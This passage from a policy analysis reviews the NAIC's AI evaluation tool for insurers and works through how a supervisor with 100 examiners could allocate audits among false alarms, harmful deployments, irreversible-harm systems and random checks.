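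Exhibit A is a short inventory. For each activity, such as underwriting or claims, the insurer reports how many AI models it uses, how many directly affect consumers, how many have a material financial impact and how many are less than a year old. An examiner who sees little risk can stop there. Exhibit B covers governance, such as the board's role and how the insurer tests systems from outside suppliers. The insurer gives details of high-risk systems in Exhibit C and describes the data they use in Exhibit D.

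The order makes sense because an insurer that uses AI only to sort its post shouldn't have to answer every question. But Exhibit C relies on the insurer's own judgement of which systems are high-risk. Examiners may ask how the insurer made that judgement, but a mistaken or self-serving label could still keep them from inspecting a harmful claims model. To test the labels, examiners could fully review a few systems that each insurer calls low-risk.

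The first steps gather surprisingly little information about outcomes. In Exhibit A, insurers report how many models they use, but not how many claims they wrongly refuse. In the longer version of Exhibit B, they mainly describe how they work. Two insurers could give identical answers even if one wrongly refuses five times as many claims as the other. Examiners can look for wrongful refusals in their normal reviews of how insurers treat customers, but it would be better to ask for the figures at the start and use them to choose which models to examine. One suggested question in Exhibit B covers how the insurer assesses whether an AI system's effects are reversible, which is a useful way to decide what needs inspection before use.

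The pilot grew to 12 states, and Fenwick expected the NAIC to adopt the tool in November 2026 (*NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*). Regulators can adapt the questions, and some states may make participation compulsory, according to Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026). A later version is called the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. It is unclear whether the NAIC adopted it on schedule.

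### Dividing 100 examiners

In the illustrative case, the supervisor's 100 examiners have 4,400 person-weeks a year, enough for 1,100 audits. Random audits would reach 22 per cent of the 5,000 deployments, including about 11 of the 50 harmful ones. Triggered audits can find nearly all 50 within a few months if the harm shows up in the results.

The main drawback of the monthly 1 per cent test is false alarms, about 594 a year (4,950 × 1% × 12). Auditing all of them takes 2,376 person-weeks, more than half the available time. Auditing the 50 harmful deployments takes another 200. That leaves 1,824 person-weeks, enough for 456 audits of systems that could cause irreversible harm.

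Suppose there are 400 such systems, including diagnostic devices and vehicle software. The supervisor could audit each once a year and use the remaining 56 audits for random checks of other deployments.

| Reason for the audit | Audits a year | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 594 | 2,376 |
| Harmful deployments | 50 | 200 |
| Harm that nobody could undo | 400 | 1,600 |
| Random checks | 56 | 224 |
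| Total | 1,100 | 4,400 |

The supervisor could improve on this by using a stricter test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, for the 4,600 deployments whose harm is easy to reverse, and keeping the 1 per cent test for the other 400. The stricter test finds 54 per cent of harmful deployments each month instead of 80 per cent, which delays detection by an average of about 18 days if the harm continues and each month's results are independent. False alarms would fall from 594 to about 103 a year, leaving time for about 547 random checks instead of 56. If none of the 547 checks found harm, the supervisor could be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.5 per cent of the deployments it sampled from were harmful, compared with about 5 per cent after 56 checks.

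Calculating the monthly results, ordering corrections and going to court would take some of this time, but clearing up false alarms by phone would save some.

When an examiner has time to follow up only one of two signals, the supervisor has to weigh the chance of harm against the number of people affected. Gillis and colleagues raise this problem but leave it open. Suppose a small lender has a 60 per cent chance of wrongly refusing 200 people, and a large one has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing 20,000. The expected number of wrongful refusals is 120 at the first and 1,000 at the second, so the large lender should come first, even if auditing it takes four times as long. But a supervisor who always followed this rule would rarely visit small lenders, and they would soon notice, so some of the random checks should go to them.
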